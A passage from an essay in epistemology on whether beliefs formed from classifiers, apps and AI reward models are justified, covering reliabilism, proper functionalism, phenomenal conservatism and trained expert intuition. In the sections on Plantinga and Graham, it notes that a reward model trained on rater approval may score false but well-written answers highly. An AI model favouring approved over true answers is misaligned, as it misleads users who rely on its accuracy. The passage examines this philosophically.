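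Lyons extends the account to inference. The believer must also have a justified belief that the premises support the conclusion, unless a primal system carries out the inference. Sarah needs such a belief because her reasoning doesn't come from a primal system, since she neither learned it nor was born with it.

Rosa may be in the same position as Idris and need a justified belief that the app's label makes cancer likely. She moves from the belief that the screen reads "malignant" to the belief that the mole is malignant, and as a new user she has learned nothing about this app. Requiring this further belief would remove the odd result that Rosa is justified and Idris, who has at least thought about the matter, is not. On the other hand, Rosa has spent years learning to believe printed notices, and her trust in the app could be an instance of that general habit. Lyons's two conditions don't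 settle how broadly to describe what she has learned.

Mei's case raises a related difficulty, because she no longer notices the word. If she often found out what the biopsies showed, her quick judgment is a learned skill much like the dermatologist's. But if she only saw the word and believed it, thousands of times, she has practised a habit without learning anything about whether the label is right. Repetition of this sort may not count as learning for Lyons's purposes, and it probably describes most regular users of most software.

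An AI system that acts on its own internal classifier can do well on this account. Lyons holds that even zombies, imaginary creatures with no conscious experience, can have justified perceptual beliefs, so a system's lack of consciousness does not rule it out. A system without conscious beliefs meets the first condition automatically. Whether it meets the second depends on how its developers built it. If the classifier developed while they trained the whole system, that looks at least roughly like learning, and the fixed layout of the network could play the part of innate constraints. But suppose they trained a reward model separately and then connected it to a finished system. The reward model has been trained, but the system has not learned to rely on it, so when it is first connected the system is in Truetemp's position.

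### Why origins should matter

Graham, who is also a reliabilist, thinks Lyons cannot explain why it should matter whether a component appeared suddenly or developed over months. In Graham's view, Norman's belief is unjustified for reasons that have little to do with which beliefs need inferential support. Norbert, another four-year-old, has a mutation that reliably makes him believe that a surface is round, with no accompanying experience and no later confirmation. Ordinary people can justifiably believe that sort of thing without inference, yet Norbert seems just as unjustified as Norman, and both have their abilities by accident.

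Lyons includes a condition on origins, but Graham argues that it is the wrong one. In Graham's example, Norco has the same mutation as Norman, except that it entered his genes before birth and lay dormant for years. Once it becomes active, Norco and Norman could be identical down to the last molecule. Graham takes Lyons's theory to count Norco's beliefs as basic and justified because his ability is innate, even though he has that ability by the same kind of luck as Norman.

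Graham suggests that learning and evolution both involve feedback. Human sight evolved partly because it gave earlier creatures true beliefs that helped them survive. A person who learns to recognise something makes mistakes, finds out about them and keeps the way of judging that works. In both cases the ability exists, or has lasted, partly because it was reliable. The reliability of Norman's clairvoyance does not help explain why he has it.

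This seems a better account than Lyons's of what is wrong with Hanna's belief, although it has its own difficulty. The chip's accuracy helps explain why the chip exists, because its makers presumably trained it until it was accurate, but it doesn't explain why Hanna relies on the chip. Whether that should matter depends on whether the relevant history is the chip's or Hanna's.

### Plantinga and faculties aimed at truth

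Proper functionalism is a family of theories on which a belief's standing depends on whether the believer's faculties are working as they should. The best-known is Alvin Plantinga's theory of warrant, his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes one of the cases that motivate it. Sam has a brain lesion that gives him mostly false beliefs. But one process the lesion causes makes him believe that he has a brain lesion, and that process never goes wrong. This belief is clearly not knowledge, and Plantinga's explanation is that it comes from a malfunction.

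Roughly, Plantinga requires that properly working faculties produce the belief in the sort of environment they were designed for. The faculties must be aimed at producing true beliefs, and their design must be good enough that beliefs formed this way will probably be true. Michael Bergmann has adapted the theory to justification by dropping the environment requirement.

The condition about truth is needed because a faculty can work exactly as it should and serve a purpose other than producing true beliefs. Perhaps people with serious illnesses tend to be over-optimistic because optimism helps them recover. The mechanism behind their hopeful beliefs would then be working properly, but its purpose would be recovery, so the beliefs would lack warrant even if many of them came true. A reward model can raise the same problem. If its purpose is to predict which answer people will prefer, it works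 properly when it gives a false answer a high score because people would prefer it.

Plantinga treats artefacts with conscious designers, such as radios and aeroplanes, as the central examples of things that function properly. That makes it easy to say what a classifier is for, but perhaps too easy to count Truetemp's beliefs as justified. Somebody designed his device to produce true beliefs about the temperature, the design is good, and the device is working. Plantinga could reply that only the design of the believer's own faculties matters. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, adds an explicit condition to the same effect, that the believer must have acquired the process in a way that gives it a function for them. Surgery of this kind doesn't do that, so Hanna's beliefs aren't justified either, whatever her chip's makers intended.

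### Functions that come from feedback

Graham's own theory, in *Warrant, functions, history*, bases functions on history instead of design. Graham uses "warrant" for roughly what most epistemologists mean by justification, and holds that a belief has it when the process behind the belief is functioning normally and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. A function here is an effect that explains why something is there. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is a function, since it explains why people have hearts.

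More exactly, an effect is a function of some part of a larger system if three things hold:

- The part has that effect within the system.
- The effect does the system some good.
- The part is there, or is still there, because of the good that the effect does.

The requirement of a benefit excludes cases like that of certain clay crystals, which build up dams in streams. The dams keep the crystals in place, so the crystals persist because of what they do. Nobody thinks that building dams is what they are *for*, and Graham explains this by saying that nothing is good or bad for clay.

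The account does not require a particular kind of feedback. Natural selection can provide it, and so can the body's constant repair of itself, because a heart that pumps blood keeps alive the body that maintains the heart. Trial-and-error learning can also provide it. A child learning to tie shoelaces tries various movements. The ones that work bring praise and shoes that stay on, and the child keeps them because of these benefits, so tying laces becomes their function. Similarly, someone who learns to tell malignant moles from harmless ones, and keeps the habits of judgment that biopsies confirm, can acquire a process whose function is to form true beliefs about moles.

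A process can function normally without achieving what it is for. For example, a heart could be kept beating in a dish with no blood running through it. Graham thinks a brain in a vat is similar, so its beliefs can be warranted even though almost all of them are false. Warrant requires the process to be reliable in normal conditions, meaning conditions like those in which it acquired its function. The believer does not have to be in such conditions now.

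### Does training give a network the right function?

Graham's examples of learning involve people and animals, so applying the three conditions to a neural network goes beyond what he argues. He does allow that an android like Data from *Star Trek* might have parts with functions, if it organised and maintained itself. The conditions are still worth applying to networks, because training is what would most obviously make a network's reliability more than luck.

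Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's settings in training, is probably feedback of a suitable kind. It calculates directly which small changes would reduce the error, rather than trying out several variants and keeping the best. One theory that Graham discusses holds that functions require selection among competitors, but Graham's three conditions don't. They require that past effects explain why the item is there, and a trained network has its present settings because similar settings brought its outputs closer to the target. Developers also often train several versions and keep the one that does best in tests, which is selection in the ordinary sense.

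When Moleanalyzer pro's outputs move closer to the recorded labels, patients and the manufacturer may benefit, but it is hard to see how the program does. If nothing is good or bad for the program, it is in the same position as the clay. An AI system with aims of its own is a better candidate. If it is trying to send good answers, an accurate scoring component helps it get what it wants, and Graham counts getting what one wants among the child's benefits. But that benefit would have to explain why the system has the component, and usually it has the component because the developers found it useful.

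One could drop the benefit requirement. Graham says it was a late addition to the theory, and the selection-based version in the 2023 paper doesn't state it separately. Trained networks would then acquire functions much more easily, but one would need another way to exclude the clay.

Even if an internal reward model has a function, that function might not be to track truth. In Graham's example, brown beetles living on brown trees survived because birds failed to see them. Their colour was kept for its effect on the birds, and a colour that didn't match the bark would have served as well if it had fooled the birds equally well. Raters play roughly the same role for a reward model as the birds do for the beetles. Agreement with the raters, case by case, explains the model's settings. If raters preferred a false answer because it was well written, training moved the model towards scoring that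 answer higher.

That is a strong reason to think that such a model has the function of matching approval. But raters may often have preferred an answer because it was true, and then truth is also part of the explanation, one step further back. This might be enough to make truth one of the model's functions. Graham's theory, however, asks for the function of forming true beliefs *reliably*, and something can have a function without having the function of performing it reliably. Sperm, for example, have the function of fertilising eggs although hardly any of them do it. Truth could have influenced the raters often enough to shape the model without reliable truth being what training preserved. There would be a much stronger case for attributing the function of reliable truth to a component trained on whether answers had passed a mathematical check.

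On Graham's theory, the process that needs a function is Rosa's own habit of believing what such screens display. The app's function matters less, because the app isn't part of her. If she has kept the habit because it gave her true and useful beliefs, it can count in her favour. If she started this morning, a defender of the theory has to appeal to some older habit, such as trusting medical letters, which again raises the question of how broadly to describe what she has learned.

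### Swampman and the lucky program

The standard objection to proper functionalism is that history shouldn't matter this much. In a story that Ernest Sosa adapted from Donald Davidson, lightning destroys Davidson beside a swamp and accidentally rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact duplicate, Swampman, who talks just like him. Sosa thinks Swampman could have warranted beliefs soon after his creation, if not immediately, although nobody designed him and he has no evolutionary past.

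Mona Simion has also criticised the appeal to history, arguing that a history of biological benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. Graham can partly answer the charge that it isn't sufficient, because he requires the benefit to have come from reliably true beliefs. Simion still appeals to functions, arguing in *Knowledge-First Functionalism* that justified beliefs come from properly functioning processes whose function is to generate knowledge. On that view, approval would be an even less promising target, since people can approve of an answer that nobody knows to be true.

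Graham responds to Swampman by arguing that functions don't take long to acquire. Swampman's heart soon helps keep him alive, and he soon begins to learn from his mistakes. Graham also denies that Swampman is Davidson's equal in his first instant, because his apparent memories of his past are false, and if he seems to see a red ball, no light from it has yet reached his eyes. This is persuasive about the first instant, but less so about the first few minutes, when Swampman is looking at real balls with eyes as good as Davidson's. Graham says that intuitions about that period are, or should be, shaky.

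Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon try to explain the intuition away. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace it to the principle that if one creature's belief is warranted, so is the belief of another creature that forms it in the same way in a similar environment. They argue that the principle has counterexamples. In *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism* (2022), Moon and Boyce also discuss malfunctions that make a creature more reliable. A software fault that happened to improve a mole program would be an example.

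If a hobbyist, by extraordinary luck, chose exactly the settings of a hospital's well-tested program, the result would be a classifier analogous to Swampman. The original program's training explains why an ordinary copy has those settings, but it doesn't explain why the hobbyist's program has them. If an AI system contained the lucky program from the start, Goldman's clauses would treat its beliefs just like those of a system with the hospital's version, while Graham's theory would deny them warrant at first. But if the system checked its early judgments about moles against biopsies and kept using the program because they were right, and this served the system's own aims, its later beliefs might well be warranted on Graham's theory, even though the program's settings had not changed.

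## The internalist view that justification comes from how things seem

Internalists hold that a user of a mole program is equally justified whether its settings came from careful training or a hobbyist's luck, as long as the user's experiences and beliefs are the same. They can also easily explain why Hanna's belief about her neighbour, like Norman's about the President, seems unjustified. She is aware of nothing that counts in its favour. Internalists find it harder to say what counts in favour of a belief when the believer has no argument for it. A popular suggestion is that the belief's seeming true counts in its favour.

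### Huemer and Pryor on seemings

Huemer's *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) defends the broadest version of this idea. According to phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to someone, that person has at least some justification for believing it, unless there are defeaters. Things can seem true through perceptual experience, apparent memory, intuition or introspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, which Huemer also wrote, gives the examples of seeming to see a squirrel outside the window and finding it obvious that nothing completely blue is also red.

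A seeming is not a belief, since a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. It isn't an inclination to believe either. A person might be inclined to believe that they will go to heaven because they want it to be true, even though it doesn't seem true to them.

Pryor defends a narrower view about perception, called dogmatism. On this view, an experience of a lamp can justify a person in believing that a lamp is there, and the person doesn't have to notice the experience and reason from it.

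Pryor also limits which beliefs an experience can justify in this way, while Huemer's principle has no such limit. For Pryor, experience gives immediate justification only to perceptually basic propositions. A proposition is perceptually basic if a person seems to see that it is true, but not by seeming to see that something else is true. "There is a policeman ahead" isn't basic, because a person sees that it is true partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat and partly by knowing how the police dress.

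### The case for trusting seemings

Pryor's main argument for dogmatism is that it is the natural view. People who are asked what justifies their belief that there are hands are likely to answer that they can see the hands, and this answer doesn't seem to need a further premise about the quality of their eyesight. Pryor will give up the view only if an objection forces him to. Dogmatism also provides an answer to sceptics who demand that people first rule out a deceiving demon, since immediate justification doesn't depend on doing so.

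Huemer's best-known argument is more ambitious. It aims to show that people who reject phenomenal conservatism undermine themselves:

- Leaving aside wishful thinking and the like, people believe things because those things seem true, or because they follow from premises that seem true.
- A belief is justified only if it rests on something that is a source of justification.
- So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false.

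Huemer argues against some forms of reliabilism. A brain in a vat believes that there are tables for the same reason as everyone else, namely that it seems to see them. If people's experiences stayed the same but stopped being reliable, their beliefs would stay the same too. Huemer concludes that beliefs rest on seemings and not on reliability. A reliabilist can avoid this objection by holding that seemings justify beliefs because they are usually right.

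Peter Markie has pointed out a gap in the argument. Reliability might be a background condition that a seeming must meet to justify a belief, without being part of what the belief is based on. Laurence BonJour objects that the argument requires only some seemings to justify beliefs. If BonJour is right, the argument is of little help to someone relying on a program, because the seemings that programs produce might not be among those that justify beliefs.

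Another of Huemer's arguments avoids this problem. Suppose that two claims seem equally true and equally well supported to someone, but only one has the external feature that externalists require for justification. On the externalist view, the person would have to believe one and not the other while seeing no difference between them, which looks irrational. Externalists will probably reply that people can't always tell which of two beliefs is justified, just as they can't always tell which is true.

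Critics complain that phenomenal conservatism is too generous. In Markie's example, a brain malfunction makes it seem to someone that a walnut tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that this gives the person some justification, but points out that any ordinary adult would also have a defeater, since people can't normally date a tree by looking at it. (Whether a seeming loses its force when it comes from a bad source, such as prejudice, is a separate dispute.)

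A deeper objection is that a feeling alone seems to be no reason to think anything is true. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, argues that perceptual beliefs also depend on justified background beliefs that experiences of that kind indicate the truth. If so, believing that a lamp is there is more like believing a label than Pryor supposes, because both require background beliefs about how reliable the sign is. Huemer replies that such demands lead to a regress, because if every source needs evidence of its reliability, so does the source of that evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who makes the demand of every source, but it doesn't help against someone who makes it only of instruments, since people can check instruments with their senses.

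### Evidence and reflection

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's evidentialism, set out in 1985, starts from evidence instead of seemings. On their view, believing a proposition, disbelieving it or suspending judgement is justified if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at the time. This is compatible with phenomenal conservatism, since seemings could be part of the evidence.

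Evidentialism gives a more intuitive result for Rosa and Idris than Goldman's theory. Rosa believes the app out of habit, while Idris trusts it because of a celebrity's advertisement. If neither has any other evidence that the label indicates anything about the mole, neither is justified in believing that the mole is malignant, however accurate the app is. If both know that their clinic recommended the app, both have good evidence, but each person's belief is itself justified only if they base it on that evidence.

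Some internalists add that people must be able to reach their reasons by reflection. Declan Smithies, whose version of internalism Byrne discusses in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, thinks that people are always in a position to work out by reflection what their evidence justifies them in believing. Smithies's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, a post about his 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, argues that otherwise a person might be justified in believing something like "this mole is malignant, but I have no justification for believing that it is". Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing that.

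How demanding the requirement is depends on what a person must have access to. Silins's *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* distinguishes four grades of access to a perceptual state that justifies a belief. At the first and lowest grade, the person can tell that they are in the state. At the second, they can also tell that the state justifies the belief. At the third, they also have access to at least some of the features that make it justify the belief. At the fourth, they can also tell that those features are what make it do so.

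None of these grades requires Rosa to understand the network. She needs access only to her own grounds, such as the word on the screen and whatever she knows about the app. The network's calculations are not among her mental states, so they aren't part of her grounds, and she doesn't need access to them. A classifier's opacity is therefore less of an obstacle for internalists than one might expect.

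### From the screen to the mole

When Rosa looks at her phone, it seems to her that the screen reads "malignant". Pryor and Huemer both hold that this justifies her in believing that it does, even if she has no evidence about her eyesight. That belief is different from the belief that the mole is malignant. If a friend sent Rosa a screenshot as a joke, the screen would seem to read "malignant" just as clearly, but she would learn nothing about any mole. Similarly, a developer looking at two scores sees only that one number is larger than the other.

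On Pryor's account, Rosa's case is like that of the policeman or the empty fuel gauge. Any justification she has for her belief about the mole is inferential, because it rests partly on background information that connects the label with the mole.

Huemer's view may be more lenient. He has suggested extending phenomenal conservatism to inference, so that a person needs only a justified premise that *seems* to support the conclusion, and no defeaters. It could easily seem to Rosa that the label makes cancer likely, although she has never seen any evidence about the app. Her belief would then be inferential but justified. But a palm-reader to whom a short line seems to indicate an early death would be justified in the same way, at least if nobody had given them a reason for doubt. Philosophers sympathetic to phenomenal conservatism disagree about this extension.

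### Whether long use closes the gap

Mei has used the app for so long that she goes straight from the word to believing that the mole is malignant. Perhaps it now seems true to her in its own right that the mole is malignant. If so, phenomenal conservatism implies that she has some non-inferential justification for believing it.

It is not obvious that Mei has such a seeming. She may only have a strong habit of believing the app, and Huemer distinguishes seemings from inclinations to believe. A rough test is to tell her that the app has broken and then show her another "malignant" label. The bent stick still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and a mole might still look malignant to a trained dermatologist after a biopsy has found nothing. If Mei's impression disappears as soon as she hears about the fault, it was probably just trust in the app. The test isn't decisive, since not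 every seeming has to persist like a visual illusion, but I expect most users' impressions would disappear in this way.

Suppose it does come to seem to Mei that the mole is malignant. Pryor accepts that training can change what is perceptually basic for a person, so someone might learn to see a painting as expressionist. He also compares background beliefs that shape an experience to sunglasses, which affect how things look without justifying any belief about them. So Mei's justification would not be inferential merely because years of trusting the app had shaped her impression. But she still reaches her belief about the mole through the word, much as people reach theirs about the policeman through the coat, so her belief is not basic in Pryor's sense.

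Smithies would also deny that Mei's impression can justify her belief by itself. A feeling of confidence can be unjustified, as when someone feels sure of winning a lottery, so it needs support from the person's other evidence. A visual experience doesn't need this support because it is neither justified nor unjustified. Hauptfeld describes a related worry, that if seemings can have almost any content, people could be immediately justified in judging that a purse is expensive or that a cheese goes well with Pinot Noir. Defenders of seemings can restrict what can seem to be the case, or which seemings justify beliefs. Most restrictions strict enough to exclude the purse example would probably exclude Mei's impression too.

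### Hila's demand for reflection

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) asks for much more than a seeming. Hila distinguishes reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons for a belief, from reliance on a source that is usually right. For example, someone may accept that there are transfinite numbers (numbers larger than any finite number) because the proof has a good reputation, but they meet the reflective standard only once they have worked through the proof and seen why its conclusion follows from the axioms.

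Hila thinks language models can be reliable but lack access to the reasons that support their outputs. People who accept correct answers without understanding them have less justification for their beliefs, and if enough people do this, fewer will be able to check or improve what everyone relies on.

Hila accepts that nobody can examine the grounds for everything they believe, and that commuters rightly rely on engineers when they cross a bridge. Rosa therefore doesn't have to become a dermatologist. People should apply the reflective standard in their own field and assess how reliable their sources are elsewhere. So a dermatologist who simply repeats the app's label is open to a criticism that Rosa isn't, although Rosa should still consider whether the app deserves her trust.

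Hila's worry about society could be correct even if reliable outputs justify beliefs. A hospital might have good reason to keep doctors who can diagnose moles unaided, because somebody has to notice when the program fails. But the need to preserve that skill doesn't show that a doctor who believes an accurate label today is unjustified.

The usual objection to such demands is that they would deny justified beliefs to children and animals. In Tyler Burge's version, which Silins discusses, young children and many animals have good perceptual beliefs but lack concepts such as *reliable* and *normal conditions*, so they cannot give the reasons that a reflective standard requires. Hila can partly accommodate this objection by borrowing Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, and reflective knowledge. But this distinction fits badly with Hila's claim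 that only internalist justification produces knowledge.

The objection is less damaging to internalists who appeal to experience. In Ohio State University's *What Is It to Know Something, and Do Dogs Have Knowledge?*, Smithies says that seeing or smelling food in a bowl can plausibly give a dog knowledge that the food is there. Silins also points out that Burge's argument counts only against requiring people to *have* certain background beliefs. They could still need justification for background propositions, whether or not they have the concepts to believe them.

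A six-year-old who sees a rain cloud on a weather app and believes that it will rain may well be justified, although she could not explain why anyone should trust the app. But she has probably seen the app get the weather right before, and her justification may depend on that experience. The example therefore suggests that she can be justified without being able to give an argument, but it leaves open whether she needs some evidence.

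### A system without experience

An AI system that selects answers with a built-in scoring component may have no experiences. If so, and if only conscious states can give immediate justification, its scores cannot immediately justify any belief.

Smithies uses blindsight to argue for this restriction. In this condition, damage to the visual cortex leaves people with a large blind spot. Many of them report seeing nothing there, but when asked to guess whether a shape is an X or an O, they are often right. They don't usually form beliefs about the shape until they learn how good their guesses are, and Smithies thinks this caution is entirely reasonable. If the unconscious information justified beliefs about the shape, withholding them would be unreasonable, so Smithies concludes that the information doesn't justify them.

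An AI system that acts on its scores without hesitation is more like an imaginary patient with "super-blindsight", who forms beliefs about the blind spot spontaneously. Smithies says that withholding belief would still be the only rational response, but he cannot support this by appealing to how actual patients behave. Actual patients might instead be cautious because they know what it is like to see, and so have a reason to distrust hunches about the blind spot that come without any experience. A system that had never had experiences would have no such reason.

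Smithies's *The Mental Lives of Zombies* draws the more radical conclusion that zombies have no beliefs. Zombies could represent their surroundings but, lacking experiences, would have no justification for beliefs about them, and Smithies thinks that beliefs are by nature the sort of state that can be justified. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* he calls the states they have instead "z-liefs". If this applies to AI, a system without experience could act on the score for answer A but could not believe that A is better.

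Many philosophers would reject that step. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that most theories of belief do not require consciousness. If aliens visited, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether language models have beliefs, and Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask whether they have knowledge in the sense of justified true belief. Few papers from 2025 or 2026 seem to address whether an internal classifier could immediately justify the beliefs of a system without experience.

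In a comment on the blindsight post, Eric Thomson offers an externalist reply to Smithies. He suggests that patients could be justified without knowing it, because scientists can establish that the patients' unconscious information tracks the shapes. A patient might then reasonably think, "There's an X there, but I don't know whether I'm justified in believing so." Smithies answers that it is irrational to hold a belief while having no view about whether it is justified. That seems too strict, since people who have never thought about justification hold many reasonable beliefs. Smithies's claim is more plausible for someone who has considered the question and found nothing to say in the belief's favour.

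Burge likewise denies that perceptual justification requires consciousness. Roughly, he thinks a perceptual state can justify a belief if the state is reliable in the environment that gave it its content. Silins objects that this makes it hard to explain why perceptual beliefs don't justify themselves. A belief that accepts what an experience presents gets its content from the same reliable connection, so it should have the same power to justify. Appealing to consciousness avoids the problem, because seeing something feels different from believing it.

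A similar problem arises for AI if a high score for answer A is the system's belief that A is better, because the score cannot then also be its evidence for that belief. The system would need a separate state to serve as the belief, such as a verdict that the score normally produces but that other information could overrule. Process reliabilists avoid this problem because they hold that the reliability of the process justifies the belief, so the score does not have to serve as evidence.

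Someone sympathetic to internalism could instead say that justification depends on access to information, with or without experience. Perhaps experiences justify beliefs because they make information available for reasoning, checking and reporting, in which case a system that could do the same things with its scores might be justified too. Jessie Munton raises a similar possibility in another comment on the post, asking whether something far more minimal than ordinary experience could justify beliefs. Smithies thinks not, because only an experience with the right conscious character can justify beliefs about the world without needing justification itself. But if two systems use the same information in the same way, it is hard to see why a difference in how things feel should make only one of them reasonable.

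But giving a system access to its scores would not be enough to justify its beliefs about the answers. A system that could inspect and report its scores could tell that A had scored higher than B, but that is a fact about the scoring component, just as the appearance of the word "malignant" is a fact about Rosa's screen. To be justified in believing that A is the better answer, the system would still need some reason to think that higher-scoring answers tend to be better.

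## Trained recognition and intuition in people

Years of training with feedback can make a mole look malignant to a dermatologist. She has this impression herself, whereas she would read a classifier's output on a screen. But a fear of missing another cancer can also make a mole look malignant to her, and philosophers disagree about whether the source of the impression affects what she is justified in believing.

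### Chicken sexers and chess masters

The stock philosophical example of trained recognition is the chicken sexer. In the usual story, she sorts day-old chicks into males and females almost without error but has no idea how she does it. In some versions, she thinks she sees a difference that she actually smells. Reliabilists tend to say that she knows which chicks are male, although she can offer no reasons.

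Real chicken sexers use a cue that people can see and describe. Hatcheries employ them because egg producers want only hens. The sexer opens a chick's vent and looks for a tiny bump, which usually has a different shape in males. Professionals can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with roughly 98 per cent accuracy. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar published a study based on an expert who had sexed some 55 million chicks. They wrote short instructions for telling the sexes apart by whether the bump bulges or is flat or hollow. People with no experience judged 18 photographs before and after reading the instructions, and their accuracy rose from slightly better than chance to about the level of a group of experts. Photographs leave out the difficulty of finding the bump on a wriggling chick, so reading the instructions probably doesn't make anyone a professional.

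Real sexers also have plenty of evidence of their skill, because instructors check their early work and customers complain when they receive cockerels. A real sexer could therefore justify her belief by inference from her record. To test whether her impression alone is enough, we have to imagine someone with the same skill who has forgotten her training and never hears from a customer. Lyons and Graham could still count her learning in her favour, which they can't do for Norman. Phenomenal conservatives hold that a thing's seeming true gives some justification for believing it. On their view, she has some justification if the chick seems male to her, but none from this source if she merely finds her hand moving towards the left-hand box.

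Seemings of this kind may differ from sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* describes an expert and a novice birdwatcher who have the same visual sensation, although only the expert has the seeming that a northern bobwhite is present. The phenomenal conservative can therefore explain why only the expert is justified in believing it. Elijah Chudnoff sets a stricter condition in *Forming Impressions*. Someone who sees only the two ends of a dog may have an experience that also represents its middle, but they don't feel aware of the middle, so the experience alone doesn't justify beliefs about it. On this view, an expert's experience can justify more than a novice's if the expert feels aware of more. The dermatologist might meet that condition more easily for a mole's irregular border than for its malignancy.

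A chess master who glances at a board and sees that White has the better position is in a similar situation, except that she can usually find supporting moves afterwards. In experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, players looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players with positions from real games, but hardly any better when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage therefore came from familiarity with patterns that occur in play rather than from an unusually good memory.

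It can also seem to a beginner that White stands better. The phenomenal conservative can say that this gives the beginner some justification, which he loses when he remembers that he is a beginner. But a child who has only played her little brother, and has always won, may have no such defeater. She would then have the same kind of justification as the master, which is hard to believe.

### Two prospectors and one nugget

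Peter Markie's best-known example, quoted in McGrath's *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, supports this objection. Two people panning for gold look at the same pebble, which is in fact a nugget. One has learned to recognise gold on sight. The other hasn't, but wants so badly to find some that the pebble seems to him to be gold. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for believing that it is gold. Markie believes that wishful thinking should not give the novice the justification that skill gives the expert.

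Reliabilists say the expert's belief is justified and the novice's isn't because the expert's training makes him more likely to see gold when gold is there, whereas the novice's desire makes him likely to see it whether or not it is there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification*, Lyons applies this test to every influence of the mind on perception. Even an unjustified fear of snakes can improve someone's perceptual beliefs if it makes them better at spotting snakes. Chris Tucker objects that a desire might happen to be reliable. In a stream where almost every yellow pebble was gold, for example, the novice's wishful seeing would usually be right, and a reliabilist might have to call his belief justified.

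The phenomenal conservative can reply that the novice has a defeater, because he knows that he is untrained and desperate for gold. This is probably true of most real prospectors. But critics can describe a novice who doesn't realise that his desire is influencing his judgement and couldn't find out, and his belief still seems less justified than the expert's.

Tucker's own reply is that the novice prospector is justified but blameworthy. To separate justification from blame, Tucker imagines Weirdo, who begs a demon to deceive him about the whole world and erase his memory of having asked. Weirdo is to blame for his deceptive experiences, yet his later beliefs about tables and trees seem as justified as anyone's. The comparison is less convincing for the novice, because his desire settles the same question on which he then thinks he has evidence, whereas Weirdo's experiences don't come from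 his wanting there to be tables.

### Siegel on the history of an experience

In *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, Siegel turns this complaint into a general argument. Suppose Jill fears, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her fear makes his face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel thinks her experience gives her less justification than an ordinary experience of an angry face would, even if she is unaware that her fear affected it.

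Beliefs clearly pass on faults of this sort. If someone believes through wishful thinking that they will inherit a fortune, and concludes that they can afford a yacht, the second belief is as bad as the first. Siegel asks whether anything about experiences prevents them from passing on faults too:

- Beliefs can be irrational, and experiences can't. But a state can help to produce an irrational belief without being irrational itself. A person who rationally believes that a spider is present, and is frightened of spiders, may irrationally conclude that they are in danger.
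- People can reason their way to beliefs but not to experiences. Most beliefs, however, form automatically, and how they formed still matters.
- People should revise beliefs in the light of evidence, and cannot revise experiences in that way. They can, however, stop relying on an experience when evidence counts against it.

Siegel concludes that when a bad process shapes an experience, a belief based on that experience can inherit the fault. A drug that makes someone hallucinate a mustard jar doesn't involve bad thinking, so the hallucination may still justify believing the jar is there. Expertise usually doesn't involve anything irrational either, so the trained prospector's belief is still justified.

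It is uncertain how often fears and wishes change what people see. Siegel discusses an experiment by Keith Payne in which White Americans saw a picture of a gun or a tool for a fifth of a second and pressed a key to say which it was. They mistook pliers for a gun more often after seeing a Black face than after seeing a White one. In a follow-up, Payne also asked how they had reached each answer. Those who reported seeing the object did not make this mistake, and most of those who made it said they "just knew". This suggests that the stereotype affected their judgments rather than how the pliers looked. Siegel's argument requires only that fears and wishes could change what people see, but a claim about doctors or prospectors would require evidence that this happens to them.

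In a later blog post, *Weakening the power of experience*, Siegel rejects two simpler explanations of Jill's case. If Jill had a defeater whenever an experience matched her fears, anyone who checked whether something they dreaded had happened would lose part of their evidence when they found that it had. Siegel also denies that unreliability explains the case. Someone who infers a second belief from a first, and then uses the second to strengthen the first, is reasoning in a circle, even though they may be no more likely to end up with a falsehood than when they started.

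Huemer replies with a new version of the argument that equally convincing claims deserve equal treatment. In his example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone opens a fridge and seems to see a box of eggs and a gun. Only the gun part of the experience comes from fear, but the person has no way to tell. Huemer concludes that the person ought to believe that both are there.

This is the best reply available to the phenomenal conservative, but it shows less than Huemer wants. The person would be irrational to treat the gun and the eggs differently while seeing no difference between them. But McGrath points out that someone with an unjustified belief would also be incoherent to reject its obvious consequences, and that doesn't make the consequences justified. McGrath thinks Markie and Siegel have refuted the unrestricted principle, and proposes limiting it to seemings that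 don't rest on something like an inference. This limit may exclude the expert's seeming as well as the novice's. If a nugget seems to be gold to the expert because it looks yellow and heavy, his justification may depend on whether his training makes the step from that appearance to gold a good one.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose snap decisions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what is going on or what will happen, and the expert must have had adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt,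 clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck, as poker does.

Chess meets both conditions, and so does some nursing. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can recognise infections in premature babies before blood tests confirm them. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were little better than chance. Kahneman and Klein also cite research, begun by Paul Meehl in 1954, showing that simple statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as reoffending at least as well as trained clinicians.

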